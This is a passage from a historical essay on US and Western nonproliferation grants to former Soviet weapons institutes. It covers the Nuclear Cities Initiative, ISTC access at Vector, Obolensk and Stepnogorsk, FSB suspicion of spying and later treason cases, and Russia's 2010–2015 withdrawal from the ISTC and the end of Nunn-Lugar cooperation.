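The agreement lapsed on September 22, 2003. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Cities Program Ends* (2003) reported that the two energy ministers had signed a protocol three days earlier that let existing projects continue, and that the United States had agreed to pay for a $9 million medical imaging center in Snezhinsk. The remaining work had to be finished within three years.

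Liability only partly explains why NCI ended. In September 2006 the two governments reached a compromise on liability for the plutonium program that American officials said would apply to later agreements, yet they still let NCI expire that month. By then both sides saw less need for it. Most nuclear city staff in Tikhonov's survey had earned under $50 a month, but by February 2003 the average at the Snezhinsk weapons institute was $262. Luongo, who had helped propose NCI, still thought ending it was a mistake because it meant giving up on helping Russia shrink its weapons complex.

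Other donors continued for a time. The private foundation NTI and the Russian company AFK Sistema each put $1 million into a business park for Sarov in 2005, this time outside the fence. A British program planned to create 2,345 jobs in six closed cities by 2012. The UK government cites a heating equipment company in Zheleznogorsk that added 71 jobs, 42 of which went to former employees of the plutonium plant. This figure is more useful than NCI's 1,600 because it shows how many jobs went to the people the program was meant to help.

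### Employment in the closed cities since 2000

Russia cut its weapons work much faster than its weapons workforce. By 2000 its annual warhead production was no more than a tenth of its earlier level and it had shut down ten of its thirteen plutonium reactors, but it still had about 75,000 weapons workers. Minatom's target date for reducing the workforce also slipped. In 2003 Rumyantsev and Kholodov described plans to lay off 35,000 to 40,000 people by 2010, about as many as Ryabev had wanted to move by 2005. This suggests that most of the reduction was still to come five years after NCI began.

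Better pensions could have achieved much of the reduction in staff at low cost. Bukharin reports that about 20 percent of the Sarov institute's staff had reached retirement age but stayed because pensions were so poor. Its director thought an extra $500 a year for each retiree would solve the problem. The institute had 18,000 to 20,000 employees, so the supplement would have cost about $1.9 million a year and let some 3,800 people retire, ten times as many as NCI was employing in 2001.

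A smaller weapons complex is not necessarily safer. Rumyantsev and Kholodov thought that retired specialists might pose a greater risk than those still at work, because they still had their knowledge after losing their salaries. People who moved away were also harder to monitor. A group of former Snezhinsk specialists took better-paid jobs in Moscow, which was a success for conversion but meant leaving a city where a commission decided when each of them could travel abroad.

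Russia has since rebuilt its nuclear forces, and Sarov is no longer poor. *Russian Nuclear Security Update #16* (vaee, 2024) reports that the city's mayor said in 2024 that it paid more in taxes to the regional and federal governments than it received in subsidies, though he also wanted another $17 million to $23 million a year for upkeep. The Moscow Times' *Russia's Vast Nuclear Modernization Exposed in 'Unprecedented' Security Breach* (2025) describes leaked documents that show Russia expanding and modernizing its nuclear weapons complex, including missile bases near Yasny in the southern Urals. Neither source shows how many people now work on warheads, but together they suggest that the state is again spending heavily on nuclear weapons, which probably makes weapons jobs in the closed cities more secure and gives Russia less reason to move people out of them.

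## What the grants revealed about the weapons institutes

When British and American officials visited the Obolensk biological center in January 1991, their hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine rules. By 1996 the center was getting about a tenth of its money from the ISTC, and a National Research Council subcommittee had toured it and questioned its director and scientists. The council considered such openness one of the ISTC's major goals. Grants gave sponsors a regular view of many institutes that inspectors had seen briefly or not at all, though the hosts still decided how much to show.

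### How information reached the sponsors

Sponsors began learning about an institute when it applied for a grant. Its proposals listed scientists' names, specialties and certified weapons experience, which gave sponsors a partial staff list for an organization that had spent years hiding its work.

In 1996 each ISTC project manager oversaw about 16 projects and was supposed to visit each at least once a year. Auditors from the US Congress visited six former biological weapons institutes in December 1999. The directors told them that members of Congress, foreign scientists, financial managers and company representatives also visited regularly, according to GAO's *Biological Weapons* (2000).

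Joint research could reveal more than an audit, because a fellow scientist knows what the equipment is for, but the National Research Council found that many foreign collaborators made perhaps one brief visit a year. Russian researchers at Arzamas-16 and elsewhere complained that the Americans who had supported their proposals then took little part in the work.

The closest contacts between American and Russian nuclear weapons scientists developed alongside the grants. In February 1992 the director of Los Alamos, Siegfried Hecker, flew to Sarov with five colleagues from the two American weapons design laboratories. Hecker (2017) recalls that the Russians welcomed them warmly. Alessi and Lehman write that such exchanges let the United States assess conditions at the Russian institutes before it had a formal program there. *When science brought Americans and Russians together*, from Stanford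 University's security research center CISAC, recounts that in late 1993 Sarov shipped an explosive device to Los Alamos by FedEx for a joint physics experiment.

Personal acquaintance also brought out details that nobody would put in a project report. At a workshop in Sarov in 2000, a Russian engineer told American experts that nuclear weapons "stink when taken apart". CISAC's *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe* confirms that he was right. The remark gave away no secret, but it showed his listeners that he had dismantled weapons himself.

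The Congressional Research Service's *Preventing Proliferation of Biological Weapons* reported in 2002 that projects at some biological institutes had helped in gaining access to others, and that more than 40 institutes had taken part since 1995. Americans who worked on the projects said the biological complex was larger than most analysts had realized.

### Vector and Obolensk

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons does not provide for inspections. After a Biopreparat director defected in 1989, Britain and the United States pressed Moscow to let them see the sites he had described. At one of them, a virus research center in Siberia called Vector, technicians admitted in 1991 that they were studying smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them.

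The three governments set more formal terms for the visits in the Trilateral Agreement of September 1992, which covered nonmilitary sites. Western teams found large production lines in hardened buildings and space for filling weapons, which was strong evidence that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. But Russia halted the visits in 1994, and the talks petered out two years later without a full Russian account of the program.

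By then, grants were also bringing other visitors to some of the same places. GAO counted 29 former biological weapons institutes that had ISTC projects by 1999 and 15 that had IPP contracts. Ten had both, so the two programs had reached 34 of about 50 institutes. At Vector, the auditors photographed one of two large aerosol chambers, sealed rooms for testing how germs spread through the air. Pentagon officials said neither chamber had been used for years. American and Russian scientists were also drafting joint proposals for smallpox research at Vector, whose managers had denied doing such research less than ten years earlier.

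The National Research Council described half-occupied buildings and overgrown grounds at Obolensk, and a poorly lit main laboratory whose safety doors needed repair. Obolensk officials later told GAO that the operating budget had fallen from about $25 million in 1991 to $2.5 million in 1999.

In January 2000 the Pentagon told Congress that the access gained through research projects had given it "high confidence" that institutes such as Vector and Obolensk were not doing offensive work. That judgment rests on the sponsors' word alone. The Pentagon was funding some of the projects and planned to fund many more, and GAO did not evaluate how well their safeguards worked. Still, the judgment fits what outside visitors saw. An institute with a tenth of its old budget and half its old staff could hardly have kept up a Soviet-scale program. But a small team improving a single strain would need only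 one good laboratory, which visitors could easily miss on a tour.

State and Defense Department officials also told GAO that the programs had kept Iran and other countries from getting expertise at more than 15 institutes. This claim is harder to assess because the evidence they showed the auditors was classified and GAO could not publish it. Officials at three of the six institutes GAO visited said they had turned down questionable offers of joint research because of a pledge they had given the United States. They had an obvious reason to tell American auditors this, but a grant also gave them a reason to mention such approaches at all, which was useful in itself.

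Sponsors learned much less about the brain drain that the programs were supposed to prevent. Researchers at Obolensk told the National Research Council that many of their best colleagues had left, but either did not know or would not say where they were. Officials at the six institutes GAO visited said most departing scientists had gone to the United States or Europe and that they knew of none in countries of concern, although Alibek and several news reports had described such cases. Visitors could see who was in the laboratory, but they depended on what the institute chose to tell them about those who had left.

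### Stepnogorsk

The anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, was the largest in the world. Its ten 20-ton fermenters could have produced about 300 tons of spores in 220 days, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Trilateral Agreement did not cover Kazakhstan, but the country signed a separate agreement with the United States to dismantle the plant. GAO reported in April 2000 that the $4 million removal of the production equipment was due to finish the next month. Pentagon officials attributed the progress to the formal agreement and a good working relationship with the Kazakh government.

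In October 2001 an American military team preparing the factory for decommissioning unexpectedly found live anthrax spores in one of its pipes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Stockpiles Cause Concern*. People touring the building would probably not have found them.

The sponsors could be surer about Stepnogorsk than about Vector or Obolensk because they did not have to judge anyone's intentions. Without fermenters, the plant could not make anthrax. But Luongo, Averre and colleagues point out in *Building a Forward Line of Defense* that the dismantling also left many of the plant's scientists without work. The United States knew less about what they would do next than about the plant itself.

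### What Russia kept closed

Russia never opened the biological institutes run by its Defense Ministry. Most experts counted four, in Sergiev Posad, Yekaterinburg, Kirov and St. Petersburg. Alibek told PBS that in Soviet times the Kirov site stored about 20 tons of plague and the Sergiev Posad site about 20 tons of smallpox, while Yekaterinburg made anthrax continuously. Some American experts have challenged his claims, but nobody could inspect the sites to check them.

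In 2002, Senator Lugar tried to visit Kirov-200, a related institute thought to be the most commercially oriented of the military sites. The Russians hoped foreign drug companies would invest in it. Officials turned Lugar away at the last minute, and the next day the defense minister gave him no explanation. Lugar had told his hosts that investment was "a non-starter if investors can't even get inside the place".

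Luongo and colleagues list three reasons that Russian officials gave for such refusals. Some said Russia had never had an offensive program, which contradicted Yeltsin's 1992 admission. Others said the current work was purely defensive, so there was nothing for foreigners to see. Still others objected that the United States would not open its own military laboratories in return. This last complaint had some force, which makes the refusals hard to interpret. A government hiding a weapons program would keep inspectors out, but so would one protecting ordinary military secrets or one that resented being treated as a suspect.

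Congress responded by limiting aid to institutes that refused access. This kept American money from funding weapons research and put some pressure on Moscow, but it also prevented engagement from beginning at the sites that caused the most concern.

The nuclear complex had similar limits, even though Sarov and Snezhinsk had received more ISTC grants than any other institutes. A separate Energy Department program offered to pay for better locks, alarms and accounting for nuclear material. By January 2003, GAO reported, the department had or expected access to only 35 of the 133 buildings in the weapons complex that needed this work. It had not started work at any of the four plants that assembled and took apart warheads. The department had also spent about $1 million on security for a building at Snezhinsk that its staff had never entered.

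A grant for one laboratory therefore brought little access to neighboring buildings. The same was true in biology. In 2003 the United States had research programs at 49 Russian biological sites, but GAO found that the Pentagon had made little progress in securing the dangerous germs there because Russia kept refusing it access.

Sponsors also knew little about most of the experts. An ISTC official estimated that there were as many as 5,000 senior biological weapons scientists. GAO found about 745, or 15 percent, on American-funded ISTC projects through 1999. The others may have had money from Europe or Japan, worked at a closed institute, left science or never applied. Sponsors had no reliable way to tell these groups apart.

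### Civilian work as evidence about weapons work

Most of the senior biologists GAO met said they spent between 25 and 75 percent of the year on ISTC projects. In a working year of 220 days, that leaves 55 to 165 days for other work. A biologist could study a vaccine for the ISTC from Monday to Wednesday and help a military laboratory with the same microbe on Thursday and Friday. An auditor who checked the timesheets and the vaccine research would find nothing wrong, because the timesheets would be accurate and the research real.

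This doesn't mean that many scientists did so. They could have spent the remaining days on Russian civilian research or a second job, or done very little, since their institutes had almost no money. Evidence about the paid days is little help in determining how they spent the others.

A full-time grant would reduce this problem but not solve it. The National Research Council noted that offensive and defensive biological research are almost indistinguishable until the final stages of making a weapon. A scientist who learns how a germ resists a drug can use the knowledge for either purpose. American officials planned, if Russia agreed, to place their own scientists in the Russian laboratories doing the most sensitive joint research, at about $250,000 per person per year. They admitted to GAO that even this could not stop Russian colleagues from later taking their skills to a closed military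 site.

The grants could also help weapons work indirectly, by freeing Russian money for the closed institutes. Alibek believed that Biopreparat's leaders put up with foreign grants because the money kept their old institutes intact until Russia could pay for them again. Biopreparat had stopped funding these institutes, yet it had recently fired the director of one that received substantial American support. ISTC staff took this as a sign that Biopreparat still had power over them. People who dealt with the institutes every week could see who was in charge.

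### Engagement and treaty verification

Tucker argued in Issues in Science and Technology that the ISTC was pioneering a new kind of arms control, based on scientific collaboration and openness instead of negotiated agreements and formal verification. He thought it suited biology especially well, because biological proliferation depends heavily on whether individual scientists choose to share what they know. Some conservative members of Congress opposed joint research on dangerous diseases because they feared it would keep Russia's weapons teams together. Anne Harrington, a State Department official, replied that Russia would study these diseases anyway and that it was better to have Americans present.

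Harrington's argument is persuasive for the institutes that let Americans in. But the hosts chose which institutes to open and which rooms to show. Suppose an institute has 20 laboratories and one of them does weapons research. Inspectors who pick five at random on each visit have a 25 percent chance of seeing it on the first visit and a 68 percent chance of seeing it at least once in four visits (1 − 0.75<sup>4</sup>). If the institute picks the five and always leaves that one out, the chance is zero no matter how many visits there are.

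The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires governments to declare their chemical weapons stocks and production sites. Inspectors compare the declarations with what they find, and an undeclared production line is itself a violation. But Russia never gave a detailed account of what each biological institute had done, so a visitor who found a large fermenter had no declaration to compare it with.

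| | Science center grants | Trilateral Agreement | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What visitors could check against | Project plan and staff list | Defectors' reports and a partial Russian account | Declared stocks and sites |
| Where they could go | Places named in the contract | Nonmilitary biological sites | Declared sites, and others if a member state challenges them |
| What they could do if refused | Stop paying | Protest | Report a breach of the treaty |
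| Typical contact | Regular, over several years | A few short visits | Repeated inspections |

American officials accepted the distinction. They told GAO that the safeguards on grants were not meant to replace arms control.

Invited visitors can settle some questions even without a right to inspect. In 1989 Soviet scientists took an American group to a laser facility at a missile defense test site in Kazakhstan, which a Pentagon publication had described as part of a secret counterpart to President Reagan's planned missile shield. The visitors found only low-powered lasers, according to von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran (2026), in *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race*. The visit could settle the question because the claim was about a specific building and the lasers' power was a good test of it. Biological equipment is much harder to judge by looking, because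 the same fermenter can make a vaccine or a weapon.

Access was also of little use when nobody asked the right questions, as in the Bushehr dispute. A fair assessment of the grants compares them with the real alternative as well as with an ideal treaty. In biology that alternative was the trilateral process, which took Western teams to seven Russian sites in three years and then collapsed. The grants reached 34 institutes in the former Soviet states and lasted much longer, partly because the hosts wanted the money. But the trilateral teams arrived with defectors' reports, looked for evidence of weapons and found it. Most grant visitors came to see how a vaccine project was going. They were better placed to notice that an institute was falling apart, or that its director was worried about an Iranian offer, than to find out what the institute had done in the 1980s.

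Tucker wanted the United States to pursue both approaches, and for a while it seemed that one might lead to the other. In December 1998 American and Russian military officials met at a Russian defense academy in Tambov and agreed in principle to visit each other's military biological laboratories. But in 2004 Luongo and colleagues reported that the four Russian institutes were still closed.

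## Russian counterintelligence and the suspicion of spying

In January 1995 the Moscow newspaper Nezavisimaya Gazeta published a leaked report in which Russia's Federal Counterintelligence Service (FSK) accused American foundations, universities and research centers of spying. The FSK had inherited the internal security work of the Soviet KGB, and three months later it became the Federal Security Service (FSB). American grants let outsiders see into Russian institutes, which the sponsors valued and FSK officers objected to.

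### The 1995 report and the hearings

The FSK did not deny that the report was genuine. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *KGB-Era Suspicions Lurk Within Russia's Refurbished Spy Agency*, the agency's officers wrote that American research centers claimed to be helping Russia build a market economy but were really "carrying out intelligence and subversive activities". They accused George Soros's foundation of using grants to buy secret scientific information. They wanted more counterintelligence work, tougher secrecy laws and limits on scientists' contacts with Westerners.

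The accusation predated the grants. According to *Almighty Soros?* (Khokhlova and Klimentov, 2026), a history of Soros's work in Russian education, the KGB warned the Communist Party leadership about him soon after he set up a Moscow foundation in 1988. The documents leaked in 1995 called that foundation a "branch of the CIA" and exaggerated the size of its projects.

Boris Saltykov, Russia's science minister, replied that taxpayers, including penniless scientists, were supporting "incompetent idlers" who only pretended to protect the state. The education and science committee of the Duma, the lower house of parliament, held hearings and asked the security service to explain itself, but got no answer. Nikolai Vorontsov, the committee's chair, thought the documents came from a research institute linked to the service, where people still saw foreigners as enemies. The committee finally thanked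 Soros for supporting Russian science and recommended tax breaks for his foundation. The service responded that it would keep the foundation under surveillance.

The hearings show that the accusers would not defend their charge in public. The hearings are weaker evidence that the charge was false, because a counterintelligence service with real evidence might also have refused to share it. The committee was also sympathetic to Soros from the start.

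### What foreigners could learn and buy

The FSK could have made a stronger case than it did. Foreign governments were paying people who had designed warheads, and the grant applications gave those governments the kind of list an intelligence officer looking for sources would want. Bukharin (2003), in *The FSB and the U.S.-Russian Nuclear Security Partnership*, reports that the FSB was especially worried about Russians who offered secrets to foreign agencies unprompted, and that it blamed this partly on economic hardship. A program that brought foreigners to a poor weapons institute every few months made such an offer easier.

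Western sponsors were also getting expertise cheaply. At the ISTC's top rate, a year of a senior weapons scientist's time cost $4,840, about a fiftieth of what American officials expected to pay to place one of their own scientists in a Russian laboratory. Dezhina and Graham found that the foreign share of Russia's research spending rose from zero in 1992 to 16.9 percent in 1999, and that at least forty US government agencies were involved in Russian science. Foreign companies were also buying into the arms industry. The Jamestown Foundation's *Duma Concerned About Western Purchases of Russian Defense Industries* (1995) summarizes a Russian report that two American firms owned more than 54 percent of the Avrora electronics plant. The share purchases were unrelated to the grants, but a Russian officer could easily have seen both as part of the same sell-off.

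In 2001, Nikolay Zelenkin, deputy head of the FSB office in Sarov, told a local newspaper that American laboratories had hired supposedly retired military officers who really worked for intelligence services and collected any information they could get, even about the city's economy. He also said that foreign services were "trying to dismantle our nuclear complex". The Nuclear Cities Initiative was in fact meant to help shrink the complex, though Minatom wanted that too.

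American officials were open about valuing what they could see inside Russian institutes. Ken Baker, who ran the Energy Department's nonproliferation programs in Russia, told Widener in 2001, "The main thing is that we're in there." The Pentagon had made a similar point to Congress about the biological institutes. American intelligence agencies probably read at least some of the trip reports.

The FSB was therefore right that the grants gave foreign governments useful information about the institutes. That does not prove the grants were a cover for stealing secrets. The Russian government could veto any project, and the institutes controlled where visitors went. Nobody has publicly shown that a grant program was used to obtain a Russian weapon design.

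Bukharin's account of the FSB's methods gives another reason to doubt some of its suspicions. Officers studied visitors' careers and itineraries and watched how they behaved. Someone who often looked over his shoulder might be checking for surveillance, or might just be nervous. Headquarters expected to find spies, and a successful espionage case could make an officer's career. If one of the 200 American specialists who visited the nuclear cities in 1999 had been an intelligence officer, and the FSB's methods had wrongly flagged 5 percent of the others, the FSB would have had about ten innocent suspects and at most one real spy.

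The suspicion also hindered the two governments' shared goal of keeping weapons expertise from spreading. The FSB was one of the main barriers to brain drain and had closed the missile course for Iranian students in St. Petersburg. But when the United States passed on information about Russian institutes' dealings with Iran, the FSB replied that it was too vague to use. American intelligence agencies had withheld the details because they feared the FSB would warn the institutes.

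### What Russian scientists thought

Scientists mostly defended the grants, which many of them depended on. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation's Greatest Advocates* argues that their support mattered less and less. In 1986 half the members of the Soviet Politburo had trained and worked as scientists or engineers. By 2011 many of Russia's most powerful politicians were veterans of the security services.

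Boris Kosyakov, a physicist who worked on nuclear weapons at Sarov for about 20 years and later managed three ISTC projects, gives a more mixed judgment. In *A Farewell to Particles*, Kosyakov (2023) writes that "cold interests" were visible behind Washington's generosity. He describes the ISTC, somewhat sarcastically, as a way to keep restless and creative people busy for no more than $300 a month. But he also writes that the Americans had plenty of chances to extract weapons secrets or poach specialists and chose not to. He thinks they had little to gain, because each side already knew the essentials of the other's weapons, and mainly wanted to keep third countries away from Russia's secrets. He remembers the scientists and junior officials he dealt with as idealists.

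Kosyakov could not have known what American intelligence agencies did with the information they received, but his testimony is valuable because he knew which secrets were worth stealing and saw three projects from the inside. He credits Presidents George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton with much of the Russian weapons centers' survival in the 1990s. If he is right, American money helped preserve the complex that Zelenkin thought the Americans were trying to dismantle.

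### How access tightened

At first, American officials tried to win over the Russian security service, the FSK. In 1994 an Energy Department delegation went to FSK headquarters to explain the department's program for securing nuclear materials and to promise that it was not an espionage operation. Talmadge (2005) found in *Lessons of U.S.-Russian Materials Security Cooperation*, a study of that program, that Russian scientists also brought security officers into informal talks early, which made a later veto less likely.

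The FSB began to impose more formal controls in late 1995 and 1996. Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, could often win the agency's agreement because he had a reputation as a hawk. In 1998 he resigned and Vladimir Putin took charge of the FSB. Former security officers then moved into senior jobs at Minatom, and Americans who had visited many times before had to wait six weeks for a visa, on top of the 45 days' notice required to visit a closed city. In 2001 the FSB turned away about ten delegations to Sarov, mainly from American laboratories. Bukharin adds that NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia had increased anti-Western feeling, which made tougher policies easier to defend.

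American and Russian scientists had found a way to partly reconcile the American need for proof with the Russian need for secrecy. Where Russian law kept foreigners out of a building, the Russians would provide "assurances", such as signed certificates, technical reports, and photographs and videotape of the new security equipment in use. In the winter of 1997–98 the Energy Department and Minatom agreed in writing to use this method at the four warhead assembly plants.

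In 1999 the Energy Department reversed its position and refused to sign new contracts at those plants and the two warhead design institutes unless Americans could go inside. A videotape shows only what the person filming chooses to record, and Congress wanted to know where the money went. But Russian law made the demand impossible to meet. Talmadge argues that the demand seemed to confirm the FSB's belief that cooperation had been a pretext for gathering intelligence. That is plausible, but the FSB had started tightening its controls years earlier, so the demand can only have reinforced an existing trend.

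Suspicion spread from weapons sites to ordinary research in 2001, when the leadership of the Russian Academy of Sciences told its institutes to monitor scientists' foreign contacts more closely. The Jamestown Foundation's *Soros Denounces Controls on Scientists’ Foreign Contacts* quotes the order's call for "constant control" over foreign trips by researchers with access to state secrets. This was not unusual, since American weapons laboratories also make staff with security clearances report foreign contacts. But the Los Angeles Times' *Move to Restore Soviet-Style Controls on Science Feared* describes a document in which one institute went further and told its researchers to report a wide range of contacts, including grants and visits by foreigners to their laboratories.

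Soros urged scientists to resist. In Times Higher Education's *Kiss glasnost goodbye, top scientists told* (2001), he said he would not have spent his money on Russian science if he had known what was coming. The Academy's leadership withdrew the order and issued a milder one, and two of its members said the rules were mainly about research with possible military uses.

Russia later wrote such controls into law. Odessa Journal's *FSB granted authority to monitor all contacts of Russian scientists with foreigners* reports that the Duma gave the FSB power to intervene in the work of universities and research institutes to prevent leaks. According to the article, the law took effect on September 1, 2025, and requires FSB approval for civilian projects with foreign partners. The article also says that the Defense Ministry and several other agencies got their own projects exempted from the new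 central database. The outlet is Ukrainian and hostile to the Russian government, so it may overstate the law's reach by describing it as total FSB control.

### Treason and espionage cases

Prosecution for treason is the most serious consequence a Russian scientist can face for working with foreigners. The table shows what the authorities accused each person of and whether the case involved a program like the ISTC.

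| Person and year of arrest or accusation | Accusation | Link to an engagement program | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander Nikitin, retired naval officer, 1996 | Espionage, while working for the Norwegian environmental group Bellona | None | Acquitted |
| Igor Sutyagin, arms control researcher, 1999 | Selling secrets to the CIA through a British company | None | 15-year sentence; freed in a 2010 spy swap |
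| Valentin Danilov, physicist, 2001 | Passing secret satellite research to a Chinese company | None | Acquitted by a jury, then convicted at a retrial; paroled in 2012 |
| Oleg Korobeynichev, combustion scientist, by 2007 | Passing data on solid rocket fuel to a US Defense Department research center | Foreign funding, but the channel is unclear | Case dropped |
| Viktor Kudryavtsev, rocket scientist, 2018 | Passing secrets about hypersonic flight to a Belgian institute | Joint research funded by the European Union, not a program for weapons scientists | Died before trial |
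| Anatoly Maslov and Alexander Shiplyuk, hypersonics specialists, 2022 | Treason, reportedly for passing secrets to China | None known | 14 and 15 years |
| Dmitry Kolker, laser physicist, 2022 | Treason, which his family linked to lectures in China | None known | Died days after his arrest |

Nikitin had helped Bellona document the environmental danger from old submarines. Human Rights Watch says this research would have been impossible in Soviet times. Sutyagin and Danilov said their information was already public. Times Higher Education's *The return of big brother* quotes a Russian activist who warned that if Sutyagin was guilty, any academic with foreign contacts could be next.

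The case that best fits the FSB's fears is that of Edmond Pope, an American who had made his career in US naval intelligence. He went to Russia for a small company, not a grant program, and was arrested in Moscow in 2000 after paying cash for a report on a high-speed Russian torpedo. Bukharin notes that he had also brought a technical expert. Whether or not Pope was still working for an intelligence agency, he was seeking military technology from Russian researchers. A court sentenced him to 20 years, and Putin pardoned him.

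Outsiders can rarely test the charges, because Russia usually tries treason cases behind closed doors. A conviction is also weak evidence of guilt when courts convict nearly everyone, and MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reports that treason and espionage cases after 2015 consistently ended in prison terms. In 2012 Russia widened the definition of treason to cover advice or other help to a foreign organization working against the country's security, so prosecutors no longer had to prove that the accused had passed on a secret.

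The recent cases mostly concern China, which makes it unlikely that prosecutors were singling out people who had once taken Western grants. 7x7's *Your father is in custody* (2022) covers Kolker, Maslov and Shiplyuk, who all worked in Novosibirsk's research district. In 2023 colleagues of Maslov and Shiplyuk wrote in an open letter that the institute had checked the two men's work for secrets before releasing it, and that they themselves no longer knew how to do their jobs safely. Kudryavtsev's case is closer to the grant programs, because he took part in an official joint project with a European institute and faced charges years after it ended.

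*Scientists risk prosecution* (Rich, 2007) reports a similar concern about Korobeynichev. Duma member Anatoly Lokot said the state's indifference to science had pushed scholars to look for Western money, which exposed them to accusations of spying.

### The laboratories in Ukraine

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its defense ministry claimed that the United States had been developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The laboratories had received money from a Pentagon program that grew out of Nunn-Lugar. Russian officials also accused the STCU of channeling funds to the work.

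The Pentagon replied that since 2005 it had spent about $200 million on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites, to store germs more safely and detect outbreaks sooner. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no biological weapons program in Ukraine. Russian-speaking biologists examined the documents the ministry had published and wrote in an open letter that the material showed ordinary public health work. In November 2022 Russia asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with Russia; three countries voted against and ten abstained.

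Russia's documents showed that Americans had paid for work with dangerous germs, which the United States had never denied, but not that anyone was making a weapon. No treaty inspectors could visit the laboratories to settle the matter, partly because the United States had rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

For the Ukrainians involved, a grant meant to make their laboratories safer had become material for an invading army's propaganda.

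### When a past grant becomes a liability

Since 2015 Russia has been able to declare a foreign organization "undesirable", which makes taking part in its activities an offense. Soros's Open Society Foundations were among the first on the list. The Oxford Russia Fund, a charity that had supported Russian universities, was added in 2021.

Re: Russia's *Velvet Terror* describes how the FSB later investigated lecturers at four provincial universities over their links to the Oxford fund. Part of the published evidence was that university staff had attended one of the fund's seminars in 2017, four years before it was designated "undesirable". A court fined one professor 5,000 rubles, or about $60, according to T-invariant's *In the Typically Treacherous English Manner* (2025). Colleagues and students also joined the attacks on the fund, and the professor's head of department said that "the enemy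 had penetrated" through her field.

The Moscow Times (2026) reports that Russia declared the Russian-American Science Association undesirable on March 3, 2026. Russian funding can also put scholars at risk. That May, investigators questioned scholars at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy about a new translation of Aristotle and put one of them under house arrest over a reporting error in a Russian state grant.

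None of these cases concerned weapons experts, and past work for the ISTC does not seem to have been dangerous in itself. In 2023 Kosyakov wrote about his three projects, under his own name and the Sarov institute's. But a prosecutor could later treat the timesheets and reports the ISTC required as a list of everything a scientist had given a foreign government. The Russian state's approval of a project would be some defense, but Kudryavtsev's project had been official too.

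## Russia's exit from the science center and the end of Nunn-Lugar cooperation

By 2010 Russian security officers had distrusted foreign grants for at least 15 years, and Russia could do without the money. On August 11 of that year, President Dmitry Medvedev ordered Russia to withdraw from the ISTC and from the 1993 protocol that had provisionally put the center's founding agreement into effect. The order gave no explanation and set a six-month deadline, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010), which predicted that the center would probably have to close.

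### How Russia left the ISTC

Six months was too short to finish the projects already under way. WMD Junction reports that the status of some 342 of them was unresolved for nine months. In December 2010 Russia told the center's governing board that projects could go ahead if the funders had approved them before the order, but only after an export committee at Rosatom, Minatom's successor, had cleared them. The funders answered that Russia would have to stay until at least the end of 2014 for the projects to be completed, according to ISTC's *Statement of the 52nd Governing Board* (2010).

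Russia accepted a slower timetable the following June. ISTC's *Statement of the 53rd Governing Board* records that Russia agreed to let all approved projects finish, to keep the founding agreement in force until then, and to leave in 2015. The foreign ministry confirmed the date in a diplomatic note on July 13, 2011.

Closing an office with diplomatic status was complicated. The funders wanted Russian institutes to keep the center's equipment without paying tax on it. They also wanted Russia to repay outstanding loans and the cost of renovating the Moscow headquarters, according to ISTC's *Statement of the 54th Governing Board*. The office stopped work after July 15, 2015, and the secretariat moved to Astana, Kazakhstan. According to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation*, the center gave its records on Russia to two Russian archives, so the Russian state now holds at least some of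 the paperwork that foreign sponsors had required.

New grants to Russian institutes had stopped well before the office closed. At three board meetings between December 2010 and late 2011, the funders approved only five new regular projects, together worth about $1.5 million and none in Russia. In the 1990s the center had committed about $40 million a year. By late 2011 it was planning to spend nearly $6 million on its own administration in 2012.

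### The expiry of the Nunn-Lugar agreement

Nunn-Lugar work in Russia operated under a separate 1992 agreement, whose liability terms Russia had refused to accept for the Nuclear Cities Initiative. That agreement expired in June 2013. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States and Russia could still cooperate on some areas of nuclear security under a protocol to a multilateral agreement on nuclear and environmental projects in Russia. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, and by November 2015 cooperation had nearly stopped.

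By the time the Nunn-Lugar agreement expired, the programs had completed much of their planned work on retired missiles and stored warheads. Presidents Bush and Putin had agreed in 2005 to speed up the work on securing warheads. Washington was also shifting money to other regions, and by 2013 the Pentagon was spending about as much on this kind of work outside the former Soviet Union as inside it. Biological projects made up nearly 60 percent of its fiscal 2016 request for these programs, with a growing share in Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa.

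The end of cooperation mattered more for the scientists than for the missiles already destroyed, because foreign sponsors were losing their main reason to visit the scientists.

### Why Russia left

Russia gave no official reason for leaving the ISTC, as Fedchenko (2012) notes in *Book Review*, a discussion of Weiner's study of the programs. Sergei Kislyak, the Russian ambassador in Washington, who had negotiated the center's creation, came closest to giving one when he said in an interview that "the mission has been accomplished" and that the center was "a little bit outdated".

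Russia's finances support him. The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Quits $1Bln Aid for Weapons Program* (2011) reported that Russia held almost $500 billion in currency reserves. The 355 Russian projects that the center's director, Adriaan van der Meer, was then trying to save were worth about $155 million, less than a three-thousandth of that. This explains how Russia could afford to leave but not why it did, since the center was still offering Russian institutes free money and a government with no other objection could have kept taking it.

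One Russian objection was to receiving foreign aid. Officials increasingly saw it as an embarrassing reminder of the 1990s, according to The Moscow Times. Glenn Schweitzer, a nuclear engineer who ran the US National Academy of Sciences' exchanges with the region, blamed the donors for this. In a book on the center, he argued that they had failed to see how important it was to change their "donor-recipient approach" over time, according to the Wilson Center's *Containing Russia's Nuclear Firebirds*.

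The center's rules partly support his claim. Russia could veto a project, but each funder decided what its own money would buy, and American auditors read Russian logbooks while Russian auditors did not read American ones. In an equal partnership, Russia would presumably have paid a share and helped choose the research. Such a partnership might also have been less effective at nonproliferation, because sponsors relied on the one-sided audits and visits to know who was doing the work.

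The donors had begun to reconsider the terms of cooperation. In July 2010, four weeks before Medvedev's order, the board adopted a working party's report with objectives and principles for future cooperation, and it kept discussing a new framework through 2011. Russia took part in these talks but still left, so either the rethinking came too late or wounded pride was not its main reason for leaving.

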